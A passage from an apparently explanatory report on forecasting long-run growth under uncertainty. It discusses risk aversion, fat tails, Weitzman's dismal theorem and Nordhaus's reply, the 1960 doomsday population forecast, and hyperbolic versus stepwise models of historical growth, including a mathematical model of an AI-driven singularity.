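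The table shows the shares for year 100. Its last column gives the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed index level she would find exactly as good as the mixture.

| Risk aversion η | Share of the 1% hypothesis | Share of the 3% hypothesis | Share of the 30% hypothesis | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% | 107 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1.07 billion |
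| 1 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 17.6 |
| 2 | 65% | 35% | about 0% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | about 0% | 5.9 |

Shares of expected utility need careful interpretation, because adding a constant to a utility function changes them without changing anyone's choices. The shares in the table also measure how much each hypothesis contributes to the value of raising consumption by 1%, whichever hypothesis is true, and adding a constant doesn't affect those contributions.

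With η = 2, the fast hypothesis accounts for less than one part in 100 trillion of the expected value of a 1% rise in consumption. Utility now has an upper limit, and fast growth brings it so close to that limit that extra consumption adds little. If consumption instead rises by one fixed unit, the slowest hypothesis accounts for 93% of the expected value. The effective discount rate, assuming no pure time preference, is 3.5%, and it falls towards 2%, twice the slowest growth rate, as the horizon lengthens.

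With logarithmic utility, the shares equal the credences at every date, and nothing about the mixture matters except the average growth rate of 2.87%.

With mild risk aversion (η below 1), the fast hypothesis still comes to dominate, but later. It overtakes the 3% hypothesis after 16 years with η = 0, 32 years with η = 0.5 and 162 years with η = 0.9. When η is above 1, the slowest hypothesis overtakes the 3% hypothesis instead, after 69 years with η = 2 and 34 years with η = 3.

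The quantity being averaged determines which extreme dominates, so a risk-averse forecaster is sensitive to small credences in very low growth rates. Suppose she moves one percentage point of credence from 3% growth to a hypothesis that consumption shrinks by 3% a year. With η = 2, that 1% credence supplies 64% of the total in year 100, and the certainty equivalent falls from 8.9 to 3.2. An unlikely decline now influences her choices about as much as an unlikely boom would if she were risk-neutral.

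### When growth rates do not persist

Rare outcomes can dominate expected utility even when no growth rate is permanent. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) study an investor whose wealth grows by a different factor each period, depending on conditions such as booms and busts. Final wealth depends on how often each condition occurred. Over a long horizon, these frequencies almost certainly come close to their expected values, but an expected-utility maximiser generally has to plan for other frequencies.

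Let q be a possible set of frequencies and G(q) the growth rate of wealth that it would produce. The probability of observing q over T periods shrinks roughly as e^(−I(q)T), where I(q) is zero for typical frequencies and larger for rarer ones. For CRRA utility, Eden and colleagues prove that the certainty equivalent of a strategy, expressed as a growth rate, approaches

- the maximum over q of G(q) − I(q)/(1 − η), if η is below 1
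- the minimum over q of G(q) + I(q)/(η − 1), if η is above 1

A person with η below 1 therefore acts as if luck will be better than typical, and a person with η above 1 acts as if it will be worse. As η approaches 1, only typical frequencies matter, which is the basis of the Kelly rule for betting.

One of their examples is a stock that gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the other 5%. Someone who keeps everything in this stock will almost certainly see long-run growth of about 1% a period. By the formulas, a risk-neutral investor values the stock as if it were guaranteed to grow 5.4% a period, because histories with losses in only 0.9% of periods dominate the average. An investor with η = 2 values it as if it were guaranteed to shrink 10.8% a period, because the dominant histories have losses in 22% of periods. Over a thousand periods, the probability that losses occur in 0.9% of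 periods or fewer is about one in two trillion.

The distortion is much milder for the forecaster's three growth rates. If chance picks a new rate every year, the histories that dominate the mean have 30% growth in 1.3% of years rather than the expected 1%. Eden and colleagues point out that both their theorem and Weitzman's rely on the fact that the term with the largest exponent dominates a sum of exponentials. That term belongs to the most extreme scenario when the rate is permanent. When the rate changes, more extreme histories have larger payoffs but are less probable, so the dominant history usually lies between the typical one and the most extreme one.

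A person can also be sensitive to both extremes. Eden and colleagues consider the utility function w − 1/w, where w is wealth. It is nearly risk-neutral for the very rich but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Someone with this utility function would put 87% of their wealth in the stock and the rest in cash that loses 3% a period, while a risk-neutral investor would put everything in the stock. Someone who saw only typical histories would see a wealthy, apparently risk-neutral investor holding cash for no obvious reason.

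Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to maximise expected utility over such long horizons. The histories that determine the choice practically never occur, so people can estimate their probabilities only from a model of how conditions change. If the model gets those probabilities wrong, ordinary data may never reveal the error.

### What gives long-dated assets their value

Asset prices show the same dependence on rare outcomes. In *On the Valuation of Long-Dated Assets*, Martin (2012) multiplies an asset's cumulative return by a stochastic discount factor, which gives more weight to payoffs received when people are poor. If there are no opportunities for riskless profit, this risk-adjusted return has an expected value of 1 at every horizon. Yet Martin proves that, for almost any asset, it tends to zero with probability 1, so its expected value comes entirely from rare, enormous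 exceptions.

He illustrates this with 400 simulated histories of a stock market over 250 years. Returns have a volatility of 16% and a Sharpe ratio (the average return above the riskless rate, divided by volatility) of 50%. Only two of the 400 histories end with a risk-adjusted return above 1, and one rises above 2,700. The theoretical median after 250 years is less than one millionth. Log returns in the simulation are normally distributed, so the result doesn't depend on the fat-tailed risks behind Weitzman's better-known "dismal theorem".

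In a risk-neutral economy, the exceptions are bonanzas, in which the asset itself earns extremely high returns. For assets that do best when people are poor, such as projects to limit climate change, the exceptions are economic disasters, in which each dollar of payoff is worth far more than usual. Martin finds that disasters also determine the value of the stock market when its Sharpe ratio exceeds its volatility. In his lognormal model, this condition is equivalent to risk aversion above 1, the same threshold as in the three-rate example.

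Martin uses the result to explain a puzzle the investor Warren Buffett raised in 2008. Buffett considered selling a 100-year put option on $1 billion of US shares, which would pay out if the share index ended the century below its starting level. The standard Black-Scholes formula priced the option at $2.5 million. Buffett's deliberately cautious forecast was a 1% chance of a decline, with an average fall of 50%, for an expected payout of $5 million. The seller could cover that by earning only 0.7% a year on the $2.5 million, so Buffett concluded that the formula gave strange results over long periods. Martin replies that the option's value comes from extreme histories that Buffett's calculation leaves out.

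## Fat tails and averages with no finite value

The averages so far have been finite, although a few extreme outcomes often accounted for most of their value. If the tail is fat enough, the average is infinite.

An average may have no finite value because of the tail of the distribution for the growth rate, the level a quantity reaches, or the date of an event. These distributions need separate treatment because a thin tail in one can produce a fat tail in another.

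### How an uncertain rate produces a power law

Suppose a forecaster spreads her credence over every positive growth rate instead of just three, using an exponential distribution with mean m. The chance that the rate exceeds x is then e^(−x/m). If m is 2%, she gives growth above 30% a chance of about one in 3.3 million, so she is far more sceptical of fast growth than someone who gives it a 1% chance.

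An index that starts at 1 exceeds a level L in year t if its growth rate exceeds ln(L)/t. Therefore

P(index > L) = e^(−ln(L)/(mt)) = L^(−1/(mt))

The thin tail in the growth rate produces a power-law tail in the level. The exponent of that tail falls from 5 in year 10 to 2 in year 25 and 1 in year 50, so the tail gets fatter every year.

The mean is 1/(1 − mt) when mt is below 1. It is 1.25 in year 10, 2 in year 25, 5 in year 40 and 50 in year 49. From year 50 it is infinite, although the median in year 50 is 2. The chance of exceeding a level that year is one divided by that level. Outcomes between 1 and 10 therefore contribute 2.3 to the mean, as do outcomes between 10 and 100 and every further tenfold range.

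The exponential distribution is a borderline case. With a thinner tail in the growth rate, the mean level stays finite at every date, and with a fatter one it is infinite almost immediately:

| Distribution of the growth rate | Tail of the level | Mean level |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, for example between 0 and 4% | None beyond a maximum that rises each year | Always finite |
| Normal | Lognormal, thinner than any power law | Always finite |
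| Exponential with a mean of 2% | Power law with exponent 50/t | Infinite from year 50 |
| Power law | Fatter than any power law | Infinite at every date after the start |

Economists use "fat tail" in more than one way. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applies it to any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential. By that definition the lognormal distribution is fat-tailed, even though its mean is finite.

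### Credence in a singularity

A finite-time singularity makes the mean infinite even without any spread of growth rates. The hyperbolic index described earlier goes to infinity after 33.3 years. If a forecaster assigns that hypothesis a credence of one in a billion, her mean is infinite from that date on. The hypothesis has almost no effect on her mean before then. A day before the singularity, the index is about 12,000 and adds about 0.00001 to her mean.

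If the date of the singularity is uncertain, expected capability becomes infinite as soon as there is any chance that the date has passed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* models AI research as a series of improvements that arrive faster as capability grows. In one version, each improvement adds 1%, and the singularity has a 90% chance of coming between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start. The chance that it comes within a year is about one in ten trillion, which is enough to make expected capability after a year infinite.

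Averaging logarithms does not help here, because the logarithm of infinity is also infinite. Risk aversion above 1 does help, because it gives utility an upper limit. But it leaves utility without a lower limit, so a fat tail of economic declines can make expected utility negative infinity.

### How unknown variance fattens a tail

Such a tail can arise from an ordinary statistical problem. Suppose the logarithm of next year's consumption follows a normal distribution with a known mean, and a forecaster estimates its standard deviation from past data. The data make a very large standard deviation improbable but do not rule it out. Her forecast is therefore a mixture of normal distributions with different standard deviations, and far from the mean, nearly all the probability comes from the widest ones.

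With a standard prior for the unknown standard deviation, n observations give a Student t distribution with n degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, its density is roughly proportional to 1/distance^(n + 1). With 30 observations, the distribution is almost normal near the centre. The chance of a result more than two standard deviations below the mean is 2.7%, compared with 2.3% under a normal distribution. At six standard deviations, the chance is about one in 1.4 million, compared with one in a billion.

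Slight uncertainty about a distribution's spread can greatly change the probability of rare events. Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, gives the example of a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing that value with an even chance of 1.2 or 1.8 makes a deviation above 6 about seven times as likely.

Taleb then considers errors in the estimated error, errors in those errors, and so on. If each layer has the same proportional error, the variance grows without limit as layers are added, but it stays finite if the errors shrink quickly enough from layer to layer. He contrasts this with the Student t, whose tails get thinner as observations accumulate. A forecaster guessing about an unprecedented future has no such observations.

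### Geweke's warning about power utility

The econometrician John Geweke showed in 2001 why this matters for the utility functions economists use most, as Nordhaus (2010) recounts in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. If log consumption is normal with a known mean and variance, expected utility under constant relative risk aversion is finite for every degree of risk aversion η. If people have to learn the mean and variance from data, expected utility is minus infinity for any η above 1. Geweke called the existence of expected utility "fragile" because a small change in the distribution or in prior information can mean it no longer exists.

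If log consumption falls by x, marginal utility rises by a factor of e^(ηx). The tail of a normal distribution shrinks faster than that factor grows, so the product of probability and marginal utility goes to zero. The tail of a Student t distribution shrinks only as a power of x, so the product eventually grows without limit and expected marginal utility has no finite value.

With 30 observations, a yearly spread of about 2% and η = 2, the product falls until consumption is about two ten-millionths of its present level, and only then starts to rise. Nobody could survive on so little, so the infinity comes entirely from outcomes to which the utility function cannot sensibly apply.

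Unknown variance also affects discount rates, and Gollier studied discounting with fat-tailed growth in a 2008 paper. The effect comes from the precautionary term, ½η²σ², in the discount-rate formula given earlier. If σ is known and growth varies independently each year, this term is the same at every horizon. If σ² is unknown, the planner has to average e^(½η²σ²t) over the possible values of σ², and large values account for more of the average as t grows.

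For example, suppose growth averages 2%, η = 2, there is no pure time preference, and σ² follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.0016, equivalent to a σ of 4%. The effective discount rate is 3.5% for a payoff in 200 years and 2.9% for one in 300. The rate then falls sharply, and a sure payoff in year 313 or later has infinite present value. If σ² instead has the fatter tail that gives growth a Student t distribution, the present value is infinite at every horizon.

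### The dismal theorem

Weitzman turned Geweke's example into a general argument about catastrophes, which he called the dismal theorem. His model has two dates, the present and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after climate damage. Weitzman asks how much consumption people would give up now for one more guaranteed unit in the future. With no pure time preference, this amount is the expected value of C^(−η).

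He writes the logarithm of future consumption as

ln C = μ + sZ

where μ is its expected value, Z is a random shock of standard size and s is a scale factor that nobody knows. In the climate case, s plays a role like that of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. It magnifies whatever people do to the atmosphere.

People learn about s from n observations, such as the findings of n scientific studies. They start from a prior proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k represents stronger prior knowledge that s is small. For any finite n, the probability of a large s still falls only as a power of s, with an exponent that depends on n + k. ln C therefore also has a power-law tail, even if Z has a thin tail or none.

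Marginal utility rises exponentially with the size of a disaster. The expected value of C^(−η) is therefore infinite for any n and k, even though more evidence makes the tail thinner.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor D under consumption, below which people die. He derives the floor from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce their risk of death. If this value is λ times annual consumption, then

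D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

A rough estimate of λ for an individual is 100, which with η = 2 gives a floor of about 1% of present consumption. For the survival of civilisation, λ should presumably be much larger, and λ = 1,000 gives a floor of 0.1%. The formal theorem is that as λ goes to infinity, so does the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, however much evidence there is.

With a fixed floor, however, the price reaches its correct value once there is enough evidence. Whether the floor matters in practice therefore depends on how much is known. The table shows how much outcomes at or below the floor add to the price when η = 2 and log consumption is centred on today's level with an estimated spread of 0.5.

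| Floor, as a share of present consumption | With 3 observations | With 30 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 13.5 | less than 0.00001 |
| 0.1% | 410 | less than 0.0000001 |

Lowering the floor changes only an assumption about the worst conceivable outcome. This makes no practical difference with 30 observations, but with three, lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the contribution by 30.

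### Nordhaus's reply

In his first reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and so does not apply to many uncertain situations. In his 2010 paper, he challenges each condition in turn.

The theorem holds only if marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. A society with this utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero, even if the probability of that outcome were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them is extremely expensive.

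The theorem also requires an unbounded tail. Nordhaus argues that scientists know climate sensitivity partly from physics, so a model in which people learn only from a sample understates their knowledge. He estimates an upper bound from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the historical correlation between the two should overstate how much warming carbon dioxide causes. The resulting estimate is about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

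Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how to combine studies. Weitzman averaged the upper tails of 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity and put the chance of a value above 7°C at 5%. Nordhaus objects that if the studies are at least partly independent measurements of the same quantity, pooling them should give a much narrower distribution. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replies that the studies are better seen as different models, whose predictions should be mixed. A mixture keeps the fat tail of any model in it. The dispute is over whether the uncertainty is sampling error, which more data would average out, or doubt about which model is right.

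Nordhaus also looks for fat tails in economic history. He collected data on output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and fitted a power law to declines of more than about 15% over a decade. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to c^a, expected marginal utility is finite only when a exceeds η. His estimates of the exponent a range from 2.3 to 4.5, depending on which disasters he includes.

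Nordhaus takes 3 as a reasonable value for the exponent and concludes that the mean would be infinite only with risk aversion of at least 4, which he considers implausibly high. But that threshold applies to the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he estimates. The correct threshold is 3, and with his lowest estimate it is only 2.3, close to the value of 2 that Weitzman uses. The historical evidence is therefore less reassuring than he suggests. Evidence on the most extreme declines is also thin, because those in his main sample all come from Liberia.

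His most useful objection may be that the theorem does not model policy. A decision depends on what an action changes, so if the worst asteroids would destroy everything whatever people did, those outcomes do not affect the choice between policies, even if they make expected utility minus infinity.

### What survives the reply

Nordhaus's objections show that catastrophic risks do not always have an infinite expected loss, because any floor under consumption or bound on the damage makes the expectation finite. Weitzman agrees but replies that the finite number can still be very large and depends on obscure details of how the analyst truncated the tail. Even if physics limits warming to 12°C, nobody knows how much damage 12°C would do.

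He gives an example of this sensitivity. In standard climate models, warming reduces consumption by a percentage that rises with the square of temperature. A model that subtracts the damage from utility, instead of multiplying it into consumption, fits the evidence for small amounts of warming equally well but implies much stricter limits on emissions.

Nordhaus hopes that people would notice an approaching disaster and change course, which would cut off the tail in another way. Weitzman doubts they could act in time, because roughly 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and 20% after a thousand years.

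The dismal theorem is therefore best read as a claim about sensitivity. When there is little relevant evidence about extremes and potential losses are open-ended, the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on where the analyst cuts off the range of outcomes. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities. That is a reasonable fallback, since the infinite result depends on levels of consumption at which no economy could exist.

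### What a ceiling does

A ceiling on the upper tail, like a floor under consumption, makes the mean finite, but the size of the mean then depends on the ceiling. The table applies three ceilings to the examples from the start of this section. The last column gives only the contribution of a 1% credence in a singularity, after the singularity's predicted date.

| Ceiling on the index | Mean in year 50, exponentially distributed rate | Mean in year 100, exponentially distributed rate | Contribution of a 1% credence in a singularity |
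|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 62 | 10 |
| 1 million | 14.8 | 1,999 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 21.7 | 63,245 | 10 million |
| None | infinite | infinite | infinite |

All three means are infinite without a ceiling, and with one, they depend on its height to very different degrees. Raising the ceiling a millionfold less than triples the mean in year 50 but multiplies it by about a thousand in year 100. The singularity's contribution is the credence multiplied by the ceiling, so a tenfold error in the ceiling matters as much as a tenfold error in the credence.

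A ceiling also limits how long a fast hypothesis can dominate the mean. In the three-rate example with a ceiling of 1,000, the index reaches the ceiling in year 23 under the fast hypothesis, which contributes 10 to the mean from then on. The 3% hypothesis contributes the same amount by around year 85. By year 691 the index has reached the ceiling under every hypothesis, and the fast hypothesis supplies 1% of the mean, the same as its credence. With a ceiling of a million, the 3% hypothesis takes until about year 315 to match the fast hypothesis's contribution.

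Physics surely limits growth, but people's estimates of that limit can differ by many orders of magnitude. If a forecaster assigns 99% probability to a ceiling of 1,000 and 1% to a ceiling of a billion, her expected ceiling is about 10 million. This average has the same problem as the average over growth rates, because nearly all of it comes from the highest value considered.

Other obstacles can prevent a singularity but still allow very fast growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that a singularity cannot occur in its basic model if the arrival rate of improvements levels off. In a separate version without random shocks, any fixed delay between an improvement and the resulting speedup in research also prevents one. But with a three-month delay and the paper's illustrative parameters, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A 100-fold gain would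 become a 10,000-fold gain after one such period and a 100-million-fold gain after the next.

### An infinite expected wait

The distribution of an event's date can also have a tail towards very long waits. In a hyperbolic model that starts with growth rate g, the time to the singularity is 1/(εg), where ε measures how strongly growth speeds up further growth. If ε is positive but may be arbitrarily close to zero, the wait may be arbitrarily long.

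The chance of waiting longer than t is the chance that ε lies between 0 and 1/(gt). If the probability density of ε near zero is roughly constant and positive, doubling t halves this chance. The wait therefore has a power-law tail with exponent 1, like the index in year 50, so its mean is infinite.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* illustrates this with a prior based on a published range for the returns to AI research, and a starting pace equivalent to software capability doubling in 4.5 months. The prior gives a 74% chance that ε is positive, in which case the model is certain to explode. Given an explosion, the median wait is 17.3 months. The wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7.4% chance of exceeding ten, and its mean is infinite.

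Li and his co-authors stress that the prior is illustrative and that these figures are not a forecast of AI development. The model also leaves out computing power and data as separate limits on progress.

In this example, waits between 10 and 100 years add about 20 months to the mean, and waits between 100 and 1,000 years add about 20 more. The mean is infinite only because it counts ever longer waits, including ones longer than the age of the universe. If the forecaster counts the 26% chance of no explosion as an endless wait, the median rises only to about 27 months.

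### What an infinite mean tells a decision-maker

Someone who needs two years to prepare for an explosion should care about the chance that it comes within two years, which is well over half if it comes at all. Very long waits make the mean infinite but don't change that chance, so the infinite mean is not a reason to put off preparing.

The mean wait would matter if costs rose in proportion to the wait. For example, a precaution that costs $1 million every year until the explosion has an infinite expected cost without discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, its present cost cannot exceed about $33 million, however long the wait. At the same rate, if the explosion comes, waits of more than ten years contribute at most 5.5 cents to the present value of a dollar payable on the day of the explosion.

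Infinite means cause more trouble when someone has to compare options. A 50% credence in a singularity gives the same infinite mean as a credence of one in a billion, so the mean does not distinguish between them. If two policies both have infinite expected value, their means do not show which is better, even if one policy gives everyone an extra $100 in every possible outcome. Comparing the policies outcome by outcome does show which is better in that case, because the difference is always $100 per person.

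Nordhaus suggests a practical test, illustrated by building near an earthquake fault. An engineer first calculates the safe distance from the fault while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once a century, then repeats the calculation with rarer and rarer earthquakes included. If the answer stabilises, the tail may be important, but the engineer can still make a decision. If the safe distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best distance, and the choice depends on where the calculation stops.

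The same test works for the index with exponentially distributed growth rates. Suppose a risk-neutral buyer who does not discount is offered a contract that pays one dollar per index point in year 50. At a price of $5, she should buy whether the ceiling is 1,000, a million or a billion, so the infinite mean causes no difficulty. At $20, she should buy only if the ceiling is above about 180 million, so she has to decide whether she believes it is that high.

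## What the historical record says about accelerating growth

World output grows far faster today than it did a thousand years ago. A forecaster who wants to know whether growth could speed up again can look at how often it has done so before, and at whether it rose smoothly or in a few jumps. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a smooth curve to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026.

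### The doomsday forecast of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three researchers argued that people differ from fruit flies because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. This leads to a hyperbolic curve,

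N = K/(T − t)^k

where N is the population in year t. Their best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and T = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years on the date. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until T. They named Friday, 13 November 2026 as doomsday, partly as a joke: according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), it was von Foerster's birthday.

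The day has passed, and the United Nations puts world population at about 8.3 billion. Pielke (2026) calculates in *Doomsday Friday*, written on that date, that the formula gave 26.6 billion for 2020. Yet the formula predicted population well for three decades. The table compares its predictions with the population figures that the economist Michael Kremer later compiled.

| Year | Population from the formula, billions | Actual population, billions | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, actual |
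|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | | |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s and fell clearly behind the forecast curve in the 1980s. Population itself took longer to fall behind because it had been so far ahead of the forecast. Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says population fell behind around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead in 1994. Anyone who checked only the population level would have missed the forecast's failure for a decade or more.

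The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The forecast's margin of 5.5 years covered only errors in the parameters and assumed that the curve would continue to hold. Predicted dates can also converge when the conditions behind the curve are about to end. Von Foerster and his colleagues took comfort from this kind of convergence. With the data of his day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

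Nautilus reports on a 2026 essay in which the economist Javier Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his time for permanent ones. Birchenall says that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000. By his account, extrapolation has also failed in the past because growth slowed.

Pielke points out that the forecast had population approaching infinity only if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Read that way, the paper correctly showed that the trend had to break within decades. It couldn't show whether crowding, policy or parents wanting fewer children would break it.

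### Kremer's explanation

A curve fitted to data gives no reason to expect the pattern to last. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) supplies a mechanism. An invention takes the same effort to create whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so if each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, a larger population improves its technology faster. For most of history, better technology in turn led to a larger population rather than higher incomes.

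In his simplest model, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. Income per head is therefore A × p^(α − 1), which falls as people crowd onto the land. Population grows until income is back at the level where births equal deaths. This ties population to technology:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α)

If every person contributes g to the growth rate of technology, that rate is g × p, and so

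growth rate of p = g × p/(1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, in the earlier notation. It fits population data from 1500 until the 1960s surprisingly well. The population was 425 million and growing at 0.25% a year in 1500, 900 million and growing at 0.58% in 1800, and 3 billion and growing at 2.0% in 1960. Each time, the growth rate was 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points per billion people. By the 1980s, that ratio had fallen to 0.4.

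The economist Charles Jones objected that ideas may not stay equally easy to find. If they get harder as technology advances, growth in technology no longer has to rise with population, which fits the steady productivity growth after the Second World War. Kremer shows that this matters less for the distant past. Even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population is still proportional to p^α, roughly the two-thirds power of population, so growth remains hyperbolic with a smaller ε.

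Kremer tested the mechanism separately from the world total by comparing societies that had no technological contact with one another. Technology and population grew faster in those with larger initial populations. The test applies only to isolated societies, because a small country like Belgium can use inventions from everywhere.

Kremer also explains why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so as technology improves faster, incomes gradually rise above their old level. Once people are rich enough, further income leads them to have fewer children, and higher output no longer leads to a larger population. This account is plausible, but by 1993 he already knew that population growth had slowed, so his model did not predict the slowdown in advance.

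### A hyperbola for world output

Output growth did not slow as quickly as population growth, and Roodman's model applies the idea of hyperbolic growth to output instead. His data begin in 10,000 BCE, and his preferred ε is 0.55, as described earlier. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) notes that world output reaches infinity by 2047 if the fitted curve is extended.

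Von Foerster drew one curve and measured how far the estimates lay from it, whereas Roodman's model includes shocks that change output itself, so a bad century delays everything that follows. A comment evidently written by Roodman on a later forum post explains why the extra mathematics is needed. If a modeller writes population as a function of time plus an unexplained error, any function fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A model has to state how likely each size of error is before data can count against it.

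Recent growth has been slower than the smooth version of this curve implies. On a hyperbola, the growth rate is 1/(ε × years left until the curve reaches infinity). A curve with an ε of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 grows at 3% in 1986, 6.7% in 2020 and 30% in 2041. Its growth averages 5.0% a year between 2000 and 2019, when actual output grew by about 3.6% a year. World population also fell behind von Foerster's curve, first in its growth rate and then in its level. The shocks in Roodman's model allow for a slow spell, so the recent shortfall is a warning sign but does not refute the model.

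Davidson uses the same output data to measure how long the growth rate took to rise tenfold. It first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. He says naive extrapolation gives another tenfold rise, to 30%, within a few decades. But if those decades start when growth first passed 3%, growth should have reached 30% around the middle of the twentieth century.

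### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The same history can also be read as long periods of steady growth separated by a few rapid changes. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) fits two million years of world output with three exponential modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before.

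His formula for combining the modes allows a new mode either to replace the old one or to work alongside it. The fit suggests that farming replaced hunting, which made the change sharp, while industry complemented farming and took over more gradually.

Hanson (1998) put the doubling time of the current growth mode at 15 years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing an early version. Multiplying by 100 for each earlier mode gives about 1,500 years for farming and 150,000 for hunting. These round numbers are close to Kremer's population figures, in which population doubled about every 198,000 years between one million BC and 10,000 BC, and about every 1,600 years from then until 1750. Population is a fair stand-in for output in those periods if most people stayed near subsistence.

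Hanson forecasts the next change by assuming it will resemble the last two. A rise of a few hundredfold takes about eight doublings, or 120 years at the current mode's pace. The current mode had already lasted about a century in 1998, so another change would be due about now. If growth then became a hundred times faster, output would double every 55 days. The message gives a much wider range, from one month to four years, and puts the change within about 50 years. That range includes growth that would not be explosive in the usual sense, because doubling every four years means growth of only 19% a year.

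Two past transitions are little evidence for such a forecast, and Hanson says only that they "weakly" suggest it. *A note on historical economic growth* calls *Long-Term Growth* the main attempt to explore whether an even faster growth mode is possible, and quotes Hanson's condition that new transitions have to be similar to old ones.

The two readings of history differ in how much warning people would have of the next acceleration. If growth is hyperbolic, the rate passes through 5%, 8% and 12% on its way to 30%, which gives some warning. If growth comes in modes, the rate can stay near 3% until shortly before the change, so a long steady period is poor evidence that no change is coming.

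### Whether the early data can separate the two

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether premodern data are good enough to tell a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. Estimates of ancient populations are partly guesswork, and historians' ideas about how populations grow have influenced some of the guesses.

In Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, from 4 million to 170 million, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. This looks like gradual acceleration during the farming era, but it depends on the estimate for AD 1. If there were really 255 million people then, one and a half times the estimate, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which is a slowdown. The true error could easily be larger.

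Even at face value, the figures between those dates are uneven. Growth was 0.07% a year in the millennium after 4000 BC, 0.14% in the five centuries after 1000 BC, and 0.06% in the two centuries after AD 1. Such a series could come from a farming mode with a constant average growth rate and good and bad periods, or from hyperbolic growth with large shocks.

Early output figures are no more reliable, because nobody has measured world income for dates like 3000 BC. Hanson (2000) explains that the economic historian Brad DeLong found a simple relation between population growth and income per head that appeared to hold from about 1850 to 1950, and used it to estimate incomes for earlier years without data. DeLong's (1998) population figures for 10,000 BC, 1000 BC and AD 1 are also the same as Kremer's. The output series that Hanson fits is therefore largely the same population series combined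 with incomes inferred from population growth, so it offers little independent support for the population record.

The comment under Garfinkel's post, quoted above, concedes the central point that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. It defends formal models because they make people state what they are claiming.

Supporters of a single curve also argue that it is simpler, because it covers all of history with one rule, while Hanson's model needs several growth modes and the transitions between them. Supporters of jumps reply that historians have good reasons, apart from any data series, to treat farming and industry as distinct changes. The Industrial Revolution reached different places at different times, so a world total would look smooth even if each region had jumped.

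Both sides can show that growth has increased a great deal without precise ancient data. Kremer says there can be little doubt about the increase, and a rise from well below 0.1% a year to 2% would remain even if estimates of ancient populations were off by a factor of 1.5 or even 3. Data quality matters more for how confidently we can predict another acceleration. If growth really followed a hyperbola, another acceleration would be almost certain, while two or three jumps would be only a small sample for estimating how often jumps happen.

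### Davidson's argument from ignorance

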